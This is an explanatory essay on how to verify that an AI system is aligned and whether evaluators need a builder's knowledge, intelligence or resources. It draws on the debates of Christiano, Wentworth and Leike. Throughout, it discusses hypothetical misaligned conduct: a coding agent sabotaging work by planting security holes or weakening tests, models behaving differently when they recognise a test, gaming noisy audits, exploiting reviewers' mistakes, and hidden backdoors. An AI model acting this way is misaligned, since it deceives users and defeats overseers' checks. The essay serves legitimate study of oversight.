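# Verifying that an AI system is aligned, and whether the evaluator must be able to build one

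## What it means to verify that an AI system is aligned

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system act as the people responsible for it intend. Verifying alignment is the separate problem of establishing that a particular system does act that way. A system could be aligned without anyone having good reason to think so. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, calls deploying a system without such a reason a "cross-your-fingers" strategy, and suspects such strategies will be common.

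AI companies publish claims about the safety of their models, but Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that most of these claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She also argues that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Even with better methods, it would still be unclear who could use them. An evaluator is the person or institution that must decide whether a system is aligned. If an evaluator has to be capable of building such a system, only a handful of companies can judge the most advanced AI, and they would mostly be judging their own products. Otherwise, a regulator or a university could do the job.

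### Aligned with what?

Here, an AI system counts as aligned if it reliably acts as a stated target requires, including in situations nobody checks. The target may be the intentions of its developers or users, or a written specification. Someone has to set the target before the check begins, or an evaluator who finds strange behaviour can decide afterwards that it was what people wanted.

The maker of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software over many steps with little supervision, might claim that it never sabotages its user's work. Checking that claim requires a definition of sabotage, such as damaging the work in a way the user would object to, other than by mistake. Under this definition, planting a security hole or quietly weakening a test so that a broken program passes would be sabotage, but an accidental bug would not. Excluding mistakes is fair, since every programmer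 writes bugs, but it makes the claim harder to check because an evaluator who finds a flaw must work out why it is there. The claim also covers only part of alignment, since an agent that refused every request would satisfy it without being aligned with its users' intentions.

Some writers on alignment have proposed a far more ambitious target than this, which is that AI systems serve people's "values on reflection", meaning what people would want after ideal deliberation. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* doubts that any such well-defined thing exists and suggests that nobody needs it. People treat each other acceptably by following common norms and asking what the actual person would say, and a user's likely objection to a weakened test is a target of that everyday sort. Some critics go further and deny that any stable target exists, an argument related to the view that no general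 check is possible.

### Outputs, behaviour and aims

Suppose the agent writes a patch (a set of changes) for the program that handles a shop's payments. An evaluator can read the patch, run it and try to break it, but this doesn't verify any patches the agent writes later.

The maker's claim covers every patch the agent would write, for any user and in any program, including during a long run that nobody watches. Even people who check carefully can miss failures across this range of situations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes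 the company's current methods and their shortcomings. The methods are fixed sets of test cases, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which investigators stress-test a model's alignment.

An evaluator might also want to verify the agent's aims, meaning whatever in its workings steers it towards some results rather than others. An agent need not be conscious to have aims in this sense. In an example from Carlsmith's notes, an AI system aims to make apples, and its users happen to want apples. When the users later decide they would prefer oranges, the system keeps making apples. Until then, no record of its behaviour would have distinguished it from a system that aimed to give its users what they wanted.

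A system's aims matter to an evaluator mainly because they help her predict what it would do in situations that nobody can try out. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) is concerned with "dangerous inputs", situations in which a system that turned against its users could succeed. An evaluator can't verify that a system is safe by waiting to see what it does in one of them. Ordinary tests can also mislead her, since a system that recognises a test may behave differently in it. If she knew what the coding agent aimed at, she could predict what it would do with full control of a company's servers and no one watching. But good aims would not be enough, because an agent that has them can still misunderstand its instructions.

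Evidence about an output can come from examining the output itself or the process that produced it. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* uses solar cells to explain the difference. A buyer can check the output by measuring how much electricity a cell produces, or check the process by relying on the manufacturer's record or the principles behind the design. An independent auditor's test counts as a check on the output, but a test by an auditor whom the manufacturer funds and staffs does not, because the buyer is then trusting the manufacturer again. Most real checks mix the two, often without anyone noticing. The buyer's measurements are convincing partly because an ordinary company made the cell. An extremely intelligent adversary might be able to make one that passed the same measurements but did not work.

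### How developers make a model, and what an evaluator can reach

A modern AI model learns how to act from data, rather than following rules written by engineers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of this process. A model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards wanted outputs and penalises unwanted ones. They then combine the model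 with tools, filters and other software to make the system that people use, such as the coding agent.

A developer's intentions shape a model's weights only through examples and rewards, so an evaluator cannot find a line of code in the model that forbids sabotage. People can also reward the wrong behavior. In *Aligned to whom?*, an essay on relying on AI agents, the software engineer Ryan Lopopolo (2026) blames some of the clumsy habits in AI-written code on non-experts who rewarded them during training.

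The weights stay the same between requests unless developers train the model further. Activations are the temporary numbers the network computes as it processes an input, so they vary with the input. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training.

An evaluator's access to these things limits what she can find out. With black-box access, she can only send inputs and read outputs, which sometimes include the reasoning the model writes before its answer. For example, she can give the coding agent a thousand tasks and study its patches. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that such sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on unwanted behaviour.

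White-box access adds the weights and the internal activity. The evaluator can look for activation patterns associated with deception, change them and watch the effect, or retrain a copy of the agent to draw out behaviour that its normal training keeps hidden. Charnock and colleagues describe an intermediate "grey-box" level, which gives a partial view of the internals. This can include the probability that the model gave to each possible next piece of text. From these probabilities, an evaluator can estimate how likely the agent was to write a sabotaged line, even if none appeared in the sample.

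Training access means access to a model's training data, rewards, training settings and checkpoints. An evaluator could use these to learn whether the developer had rewarded the agent for passing tests by any means available, or when a suspicious behavior first appeared. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the training data and the whole training process as part of white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues treat information about training as a separate category. Keeping training access separate from white-box access is helpful because anyone can download the weights of some models without learning much about how their developers trained them.

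### Claims, witnesses and verifiers

In computer science, generation means producing an object that has a wanted property, and verification means establishing that a given object has it. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Finding them takes some searching, but checking the answer, 83 and 97, takes one multiplication. The pair is a witness, which is extra evidence that makes a claim easier to check. It doesn't matter here who supplied the witness, because the product is 8,051 even if a superintelligence proposed the numbers.

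"8,051 has a divisor other than 1 and itself" is an existential claim, meaning that at least one such number exists, so a single example proves it. "8,053 is prime" is a universal claim, meaning that no whole number between 1 and 8,053 divides it. A single counterexample would refute it, but a partial list of failed divisions does not prove it. One can prove it by completing the list. For much larger primes, where nobody could complete the list, mathematicians can write a short proof that rules out all the possible divisors at once, and that proof serves as the witness.

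The claim about the coding agent is universal. Let X be the set of all situations the agent could meet, and let S(x) mean that it commits sabotage in situation x. The maker claims:

for every x in X, not S(x).

The denial of that claim is existential:

for some x in X, S(x).

A critic can show that an AI system commits sabotage with one recorded case and good grounds for calling it sabotage. The maker cannot show that the system never does so by testing every case, because there are far too many possible programs, users and instructions. The maker needs an argument that also covers untested situations. It could instead make a weaker claim, such as that sabotage occurs in fewer than one task in a million. A random sample of tasks would give more direct evidence about that claim.

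A verifier, in the formal sense, is a procedure that accepts or rejects a claim, with or without a witness. It is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and complete if it never rejects a true one when given a suitable witness, if it relies on one. Either property is easy to get alone, since a procedure that rejects every system is sound and one that approves every system is complete. Evaluators of AI systems more often speak of false negatives, which are dangers that go undetected, and false positives, which are overestimates of danger. When the claim is that a system is safe, a false negative is a failure of soundness and a false positive is a failure of completeness.

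Formal verifiers give a yes or a no, but people also use "verify" more loosely. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* it means reaching justified confidence, and Carlsmith does not think anyone should aim for proof or a guarantee. Some disagreements about whether alignment is verifiable arise from this difference in meaning, because a person who denies it may mean only that no proof is available, while a person who affirms it may mean that there is good evidence.

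### What "able to build one" could mean

The idea that an evaluator needs a capability comparable to the builder's has three readings.

On one reading, the capability the evaluator needs is knowing how to build an aligned system. For the coding agent, that means knowing which training methods produce an agent that does not commit sabotage, and why they work. Knowing how to train an agent that codes well is not enough. If nobody yet knows how to build an aligned system, then on this reading nobody can verify alignment, including the companies that build the systems.

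On another reading, the evaluator must be as intelligent as the system she judges, though perhaps only in the field where it works. Lopopolo can see the faults in a model's code because of long experience writing software, and so hesitates to trust the same model in accounting or law, where Lopopolo could not spot them. A person can be an expert programmer without knowing how to train a model.

On the remaining reading, being able to build an AI system means having the builder's resources and access. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The developer also holds the weights and the training records. A company can share some of this with outsiders. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026 by the outside research group Transluce, describes an agreement for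 Transluce staff to work at OpenAI for six weeks and examine its internal alignment tests. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names three more outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. None of these groups has to train a leading model to take part.

Different people can have these capabilities. Suppose a large shop trains its own bookkeepers, and the owner wants to know whether one of them is honest. The head of training knows how to turn a recruit into a reliable bookkeeper, although the best recruits soon surpass him at accounts. An outside accountant is as good at accounts as any of them, but has never trained anybody and sees only the ledgers that the shop hands over. The owner paid for the training and can open every drawer and personnel file, but cannot read a balance sheet. She may still discover a theft by counting the cash in the till, but if the bookkeeper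 has hidden it in the books, she will probably need the accountant.

### Four views

Writers on the subject take four main positions, and some of them are compatible with one another.

- Checking is easier than building. People who could not make an aligned system could still recognise one, so an evaluator can have less know-how, intelligence or resources than the builder.
- An evaluator needs the builder's knowledge. Telling an aligned system from one that merely appears aligned requires an understanding of how alignment comes about and how it fails, which is the same understanding that a builder needs.
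- No general check exists. No single procedure can take any AI system whatever and correctly decide whether it is aligned, however clever or well equipped the people who run it.
- Builders should make systems that others can check. Whether anyone can verify a system depends on how its builders designed it, so they should plan for verification from the start and supply the evidence along with the system.

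## The view that checking is easier than building

On this view, an evaluator who can't build an AI system can still judge one, much as a buyer can judge a phone without being able to make it. The most precise version of this idea comes from computer science, but it is about puzzles and calculations, not AI systems.

### P versus NP

A Sudoku puzzle is a grid of 81 cells, some already filled in. The solver must fill the rest with the digits 1 to 9 so that no digit repeats in any row, column or three-by-three box. Checking a finished grid means checking nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and confirming that the original digits are unchanged. Finding a solution is harder, since a puzzle with 51 blank cells has 9^51 possible fillings, more than 10^48. Solvers rule out most of these without trying them, and a computer can finish an ordinary puzzle almost instantly, but the gap between checking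 and solving widens on larger grids. On a grid with n² rows and n² columns, a checker reads each of the n⁴ cells three times, so the work grows in proportion to the number of cells. Every known method of solving such puzzles takes far longer than checking on the hardest large grids.

Computer scientists describe this gap with two classes of yes-or-no problems. P is the class of problems that some procedure can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short witnesses that a procedure can check in polynomial time. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there are a polynomial p and a polynomial-time verifier V such that, for every input x:

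the answer for x is yes if and only if V(x, w) accepts for some witness w of length at most p(|x|).

Here |x| is the length of x. For Sudoku, x is the unfinished puzzle, the question is whether it has a solution, and w is a finished grid. Every problem in P is also in NP, because V can ignore the witness and solve the problem itself. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, Sudoku generalized to grids of any size is one of those problems. Factoring large numbers shows a similar gap in practice. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, though checking them takes a split second.

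Even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that checking is easier than building in general. NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, and the proof would not establish how many practical problems resemble them. Outside NP, building can be easier than checking. For example, it is easy to write a program that halts, but no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

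NP guarantees short witnesses only for "yes" answers. A finished grid proves that a puzzle has a solution, but nobody knows of a kind of short witness that would work for every unsolvable puzzle. The maker's claim that a coding agent never commits sabotage is like the claim that a puzzle has no solution, while a critic's recorded case of sabotage is like a finished grid.

### Leike's plan for alignment research

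Outside mathematics, the case for this view rests mostly on experience. Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, collected examples in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and managers spend far less time assessing employees than the employees spend working. Leike's examples also include a case where checking fails. Buyers can't test a nutritional supplement without expensive laboratory equipment, and low-quality supplements often flood the market.

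His figures come from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that had separate committees review some of the same papers. By his estimate, writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12. Yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and on accepting the top-rated papers 94% of the time. The 77% is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, mostly on rejections. Committees can also agree because they missed the same error.

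Leike thinks alignment research, too, is easier to evaluate than to produce. He argues that otherwise a person who solved the alignment problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to find a solution alone. Critics reply that researchers rely partly on each other's honesty. Human authors make mistakes but rarely design a proposal that looks right and is meant to fail, whereas an AI system trained to win reviewers' approval might.

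One critic illustrated this worry by supposing that 2^200 possible proposals would persuade a reviewer but only 2^100 of them would work. A system that picked at random among the persuasive proposals would find a working one about once in 2^100 attempts, so something other than the reviewer's approval would have to steer it towards those that work. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that the same reasoning would rule out good work by human researchers, who do sometimes produce it. He also objected that the argument treats the evaluator's skill as almost irrelevant, when fewer bad proposals would persuade a better evaluator.

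Leike's plan starts with a "minimal viable product", the simplest AI system that can do alignment research well enough to speed it up, so no one has to evaluate a superintelligence at the start. The system need not be fully aligned or report every flaw it has detected. Its developers can keep it off the internet and discard any work they cannot rigorously evaluate. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Leike explained that the system would first work out how to align its successor, which would then take on harder problems.

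Throwing away work that nobody can evaluate is safe only if researchers know which work that is. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, called this one of the core difficulties, because a system might offer proposals with flaws that people would struggle to find. The difficulty also varies with the type of research. *Can we safely automate alignment research* predicts that experimental work will be easier to evaluate than conceptual work, which people can often check only by thinking about it.

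By January 2026 Leike had moved to Anthropic and was more optimistic than ever. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he reports that the company's Claude models were writing almost all of his team's research code. He expects researchers to understand the work of a human-level system because alignment is "our domain of expertise after all". But he also reports little progress on hard tasks without clear right answers, even though his team spent much of 2025 on them. The appeal to expertise limits what the plan can show, because judging research in one's own field may require much of the same knowledge as producing it, even though it takes less labour. The plan also relies on researchers to judge research proposals, and a sound proposal does not establish that a system built from it is aligned.

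### Confirming a flaw and ruling out flaws

Christiano supports the view with everyday evidence. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit, and people can tell whether a program is useful to them more easily than they can write one. A critic objected that these checks look easy only because nobody expects them to catch everything, and that hardly anyone would agree to review papers if missing an error carried the death penalty. Christiano replied that nobody would write papers either if making an error carried the same penalty. He argued that people need a meaningful chance of catching fraud in order to delegate work, but don't need certainty.

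An evaluator can also reject work when she can't tell whether it meets the standard. If she asks for a pile of sand at least six inches high and gets one so close to six inches that she can't measure the difference, she can ask for a taller pile. She can likewise return a code patch that is too tangled to check. This procedure is incomplete because it will reject some good work, but it can still be sound if she recognises when she is unsure.

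Christiano concedes that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. A defender has to search all of the code for a flaw that an attacker could have hidden anywhere. But he claims that once someone finds a flaw, a correct report of it is easy to confirm. Suppose a critic, which could be another AI system, says that the coding agent's patch lets a customer order minus three shirts and receive a refund. The evaluator can place that order on a test copy of the shop and see whether it issues the refund. She doesn't need the skill to write the patch or the patience to find the bug.

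Christiano asked for counterexamples, meaning software with a vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. He had looked at entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look. His opponent answered that people would rarely notice counterexamples even if they were common. Christiano thought they could still look for milder cases, such as flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and settle disputes by attacking the software.

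Some alignment failures are harder to confirm than a faulty refund, because nobody can safely give an agent the chance to seize a company's servers to see whether it would. Leike raises a related problem with code that might contain a hidden attack. An evaluator who is afraid to run the code may find it easier to rewrite the program from scratch.

The larger gap in the argument is that confirming reported flaws does not show that none remain. An evaluator could fix each flaw a critic reports until the critic finds no more. She would then have to judge how likely it is that flaws remain, which depends on how often the critic misses them.

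Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a patch contains a security hole, and the critic finds nine out of ten such holes. If it reports nothing, the chance of a hole falls to about 9%:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.09.

If the agent hid the hole so well that the critic would find it one time in ten, the chance would fall only to about 47%. In a 2023 talk, Leike proposed measuring how well evaluators detect flaws by planting known flaws in real answers and seeing whether people find them. But a capable system might hide its own flaws better than the planted ones are hidden.

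Christiano's argument therefore applies much better to exposing misaligned systems than to certifying aligned ones. Exposing flaws can still make systems safer, since every confirmed report leads developers to fix a flaw or keep a bad system out of use.

### Wei's conditions

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei proposes the "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify. A Sudoku grid largely meets them, but a claim about alignment mostly does not.

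| Condition | A finished Sudoku grid | "This agent never sabotages its user's work" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what counts as good | The rules settle it | People agree on clear cases, but may dispute whether a flaw was a mistake |
| Fast: a check takes seconds | Yes, by computer | Sometimes for one patch, never for every situation |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes for automated tests, but not for careful human reading |
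| Low noise: the result closely tracks quality | Yes | Not if the agent behaves better when it recognises a test |
| Continuous reward: solutions are easy to rank | By the number of errors | By the rate of sabotage in tests, which may differ from the rate elsewhere |

Wei does not think checking is always easier. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. The claim about the agent is like the diet because its most important consequences may appear only after long use.

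Preparation can make checking easier. A teacher with an answer key can mark a competition problem in seconds, and a good set of test cases makes a program similarly quick to check. For a coding agent, someone could write a careful definition of sabotage and build a large collection of tasks designed to elicit it. Other evaluators could then reuse both with little effort, although the people who prepared them would have needed to know what sabotage looks like.

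The fourth condition, that the measure has little noise, causes the most trouble. Anthropic already scores its models with automated audits, in which one AI agent tries to provoke misbehaviour and another model judges the result. The scores improved over 2025. Leike considers these audits the best available measure of alignment, though a very imperfect one. By Wei's law, developers can train a model to improve on any such measure. If the measure is noisy, the model may learn to do well on it without becoming equally well aligned.

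### Machine-checked mathematics

The best evidence for this view comes from recent mathematics, where the check can be almost free of noise. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the three because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the 722 came with code for Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, but none of the three withdrawn manuscripts did.

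A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of the proof follows from earlier steps by fixed logical rules. Checking a step takes no insight into why the proof works, however ingenious the step is. Adam Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is right, all that matters in principle is that a proof exists.

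People can rely on proofs that they could not have found and may not even understand. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked others to formalise a theorem of his because he still had small doubts about its proof. A team led by Johan Commelin verified it in the proof assistant Lean, with only minor corrections, without fully understanding it. In November 2026 the same method worked for an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *Riemann con leche* (Joachim Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians rushed to check the Lean proof with a checker Breitner had just created.

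The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), writes that Lean now comes with four additional kernels in response, so that if a bug makes one accept an invalid proof, another will probably reject it. Claude models wrote one of these, Breitner's checker con-leche, under his close supervision. They also wrote a proof that its rules cannot lead to a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. Users must still trust the software that turns a kernel's code into a running program, though a version of con-leche in another programming language reduces the risk from bugs in that software.

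A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means, so someone has to understand the statement even if nobody understands the proof. If a file defines "prime" so that 1 counts as prime, a kernel will correctly accept a proof that 1 is prime. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, built several small files with similar tricks. Three of them passed every kernel check, and only a person reading the definitions could catch the problem. For this reason, Xena advises readers to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and notes that nobody had yet done so systematically for OpenAI's release.

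A similar check on an AI system would need a formal theory of what it means for the system to be aligned. Leike wrote in *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* (2022) that no such theory existed and that he was not sure how to approach one. The theory would have to handle people's inconsistent preferences and tasks they do not understand. Even with such a theory, someone would have to prove that a network with billions of weights satisfies it. Leike estimated that GPT-3, a 2020 model, has about 10^10,000 possible inputs.

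AI may make proving a property easier than stating it formally. Langley recalls that the engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the code, and he expects language models to do much of that work. A programmer could already state formally that the shop's payment program never refunds more than a customer paid, and then ask an AI system for a proof. Stating formally that the agent never sabotages its user's work is much harder, because what counts as sabotage depends on what the user would object to and on whether the agent made an honest mistake.

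## The view that an evaluator needs the builder's knowledge

On this view, an evaluator can check only for the faults she knows about, and learning what can go wrong with an AI system requires most of the knowledge needed to build a good one. The alignment researcher John Wentworth is its most persistent advocate and has repeatedly argued the point with Christiano. He starts with an example from computing in which building is easier than checking.

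### Halting programs and semiprimes

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth points out that anyone can write a program that halts (eventually stops running), such as one that just prints "hello".

No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose someone had such a procedure, called H. She could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would halt if it ran on its own text. D loops forever if H predicts that the program would halt, and halts if H predicts that it would run forever. When she runs D on its own text, D does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D.

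Critics objected that Wentworth was comparing writing one program with judging all programs. An evaluator given the "hello" program can see that it halts. Someone who writes a more complicated program and knows that it halts must have a reason for thinking so. She may have a proof or have used a method that produces only halting programs, such as avoiding loops and all other repetition. If she shares that reason, the evaluator can check it.

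One commenter thought semiprimes made a better example. A semiprime, such as 8,051, is the product of two primes. Anyone with a computer can make a huge one by multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Someone who sees only the product has no known quick way to confirm that it is a semiprime without factoring it, which is practically impossible at that size. If the maker reveals the two primes, the check is easy.

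The person checking the semiprime may be as clever as its maker and know as much about how to make one. She lacks only the two primes, so this example supports the reading that an evaluator needs the builder's access. The halting example supports none of the three readings, because no one could decide every case even with the builder's knowledge, intelligence or resources.

Even full access to an AI system might not be enough to verify that it is aligned. The maker of a semiprime knows its factors because she chose them, but nobody chose a model's individual weights. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects AI systems to end up caring about things that were only correlated with the training signal. He compares them to humans, whom evolution selected for spreading their genes and who ended up liking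 ice cream. If he is right, a developer could share every file it has without giving the evaluator any knowledge comparable to the semiprime's factors.

### Rejecting whatever is unclear

Christiano answers the halting example by rejecting any program that doesn't obviously halt. Suppose he asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic, stopping only if it finds one. He can reject it and ask for a simpler program without working out whether it halts. He gives the same answer to Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to other properties of programs.

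Wentworth replied that this works only if the evaluator notices that something is unclear. An adversary would search for a program that she would confidently misjudge. If the coding agent's patch is tangled, she will ask for an explanation, but a simple-looking patch with a well-hidden flaw gives her no reason to ask. A commenter on Wentworth's later essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* expected a good reviewer to make such mistakes only rarely and thought that a well-designed system could tolerate a few. That is reasonable when the code comes from honest colleagues, but an adversary decides which code the reviewer sees.

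Wentworth also argues that checking seems easy in everyday life because people mostly delegate tasks whose results they can check. Those tasks are the easiest to outsource and so the most likely to make money. If he is right, we can learn little about other kinds of tasks from a long record of successful delegation.

### Selection against a flawed judge

An AI system doesn't have to intend any deception for its work to exploit a judge's mistakes. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves one unsound proposal in 1,000. A system that can write only unsound proposals, and submits one at random, will get it approved 0.1% of the time. If the system can first try out 5,000 drafts on an accurate model of her judgement and submit one that passes, it will succeed more than 99% of the time:

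1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 0.993.

The reviewer is as careful as before, but the search has found the rare cases she gets wrong. Training a system on her approval can have a similar effect, because it reinforces whatever she approved, including behavior she approved only by mistake.

Wentworth made this objection to Leike's plan in a forum discussion, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, which is also the source of the example of 2^200 persuasive proposals, of which only 2^100 would work. The example starts with all 2^10,000 possible strings of 10,000 ones and zeros. Perhaps 2^1,000 of these encode coherent English, and 2^200 of those are alignment proposals that look promising to a reviewer. Each bit of selection halves the number of candidates, so narrowing the persuasive proposals down to the ones that work takes another 100 bits, which cannot come from selecting harder for proposals that look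 promising.

Longer scrutiny can rule out more of the bad proposals. The commenter guessed that 2^300 proposals might pass a quick check during training, 2^250 might persuade Christiano after a day's thought, 2^200 after a month and 2^150 after five years. Even after five years, a proposal picked at random from those that persuaded him would have only a one in 2^50 chance of working, or about one in 10^15.

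These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on picking ideas at random, which no researcher does. The commenter made this point too. The missing 100 bits come from the way researchers work when they are trying to find the truth. They explore only a tiny part of the space of persuasive ideas, and most of the ideas in that part are true.

The value of a reviewer's approval therefore depends on how often the system produces sound work compared with work that is unsound but convincing. If the same reviewer approves every sound draft, and one draft in 100 is sound, the first draft she approves has about a 91% chance of being sound. If only one in 100,000 is sound, the chance is about 1%.

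Christiano agrees that fooling people is easier than doing good work if they look only briefly. But he thinks good work soon becomes the easier option when they take a long time and have well-informed critics pointing out holes. In another discussion, he argued that a firm trying its hardest to make a computer chip that people would think useful would typically make a useful one, since a convincing fake would be much harder to produce. An alignment proposal is harder to check than a chip, which buyers can run and time, because no one can run the proposal in the situations where its failure would be a disaster.

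Wentworth argues that human authors also have an advantage AI systems may lack, because people can inspect some of their own thinking and show it to others, and they find it harder to fake a whole train of thought than a conclusion. An AI system might think so differently from people that it would find writing a plausible human argument easier than reasoning that way. Leike, too, thought it unlikely that people could reliably avoid accepting bad proposals without help, and he hoped that AI assistance would make this possible. He worried less about people rejecting good proposals, because a system can always produce more.

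This argument mainly supports the reading that an evaluator must be as intelligent as the system, since the danger grows as the system gets better at searching and the evaluator does not. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Joshua Clymer (2025) sums up a related worry about the evaluator's knowledge as "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want AI to do alignment research because they don't know how to do it themselves, so a system trained on their judgements may repeat their mistakes.

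Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, put this worry to Clymer with an imagined case. In it, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, wants an AI in 2020 to tell it whether its forecast of advanced AI by 2050 is groundless. Whenever the foundation holds an essay contest about its own errors, its judges give the prize to someone who says the risks are even smaller than the foundation believed. An AI trained on those judges' approval would learn to write reassuring essays, even if it had no wish to deceive them.

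### Clients who cannot judge experts

Wentworth makes his fullest case in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't make the client see that this is impossible. Wentworth thinks that in practice the client is at least as likely to hire someone equally clueless, or someone happy to hide the problems. The client needs some expertise too, to tell real experts from confident frauds. He quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who argued that a company without good taste can't get beautiful products by hiring a great designer, because it won't recognise one.

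His example from AI involves an early language model that continues whatever text it receives. A user asks it whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internal activity and correctly reports that it is only working out what text usually follows such a question. Their boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive them and trusts the answer. But neither of them has asked whether the answer has anything to do with what would actually happen. Since they don't know anything has gone wrong, they can't learn from the failure.

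This case supports the view that an evaluator must know how to build an aligned system. Wentworth recommends that the client learn more about alignment, and he expects even partial knowledge to help. A boss who had thought about failures other than deception would be more likely to notice the mistake. But Wentworth thinks the relevant expertise is in aligning systems much smarter than people, and he doubts that anyone will have much of it soon.

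Critics replied that people constantly outsource work they couldn't do, as when Tim Cook ran Apple without being able to design an iPhone. Wentworth answered that a leader needs to be able to do each piece of the work, except for parts standard enough to buy. He guessed that Steve Jobs more or less met this condition and Cook did not, and he considered this a major reason why Apple had not produced anything as important since Jobs. The case counts against the need for the builder's know-how if Cook could judge the phones, but supports it if Wentworth is right about Jobs. Wentworth's explanation is hard to test, though, because a company can fail to repeat an enormous success for many reasons.

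Wentworth's uncle, who works in the septic business, is a more modest example. He hired someone to write an app for keeping track of customers, and it was slow and full of bugs. A critic pointed out that people can see an app is slow without knowing how to program. Wentworth agreed, and said that his uncle had noticed. But his uncle could not tell which developers were competent, and he couldn't afford to keep paying developers to build the whole app until he found a good one. He would have been helped by knowing how to program or by having enough money to keep trying.

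Another critic argued that a sponsor without expertise can offer a prize. President Kennedy could have promised $500 million to any American organisation that proved it had landed astronauts on the moon, without understanding rockets himself. For this to work, the critic said, the goal must be achievable, people must be able to verify success, and the sponsor must be able to say what he wants and make a believable promise to pay.

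Vaccines show how much depends on being able to verify success. A trial compares people who receive a vaccine with people who don't, so it can show that an mRNA vaccine works even to someone who couldn't design one. Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774, could have offered a fortune for a vaccine, but there was then no standard way to find out whether a medicine worked. A modern trial takes money and volunteers, which gives some support to the reading about resources, though its organisers don't need the manufacturer's laboratory. They also need to know how to run a trial, which is different from knowing how to make a vaccine.

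The critic agreed that alignment has no equivalent of a vaccine trial, but argued that without one people can't trust solutions from human researchers either. Wentworth replied that people can improve their understanding, and so get better at checking solutions. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* saw a lasting difference between making AI more capable and making it aligned, because people can eventually tell from revenue and chip production whether AI has become more capable, but can evaluate alignment only with their own judgement, which may be faulty.

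### Hard to check, or harder to check than to build?

In 2024 Wentworth extended his argument to the things in his house. He claimed that if he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find faults he hadn't noticed but would gladly have paid to fix. Buyers can't see these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them.

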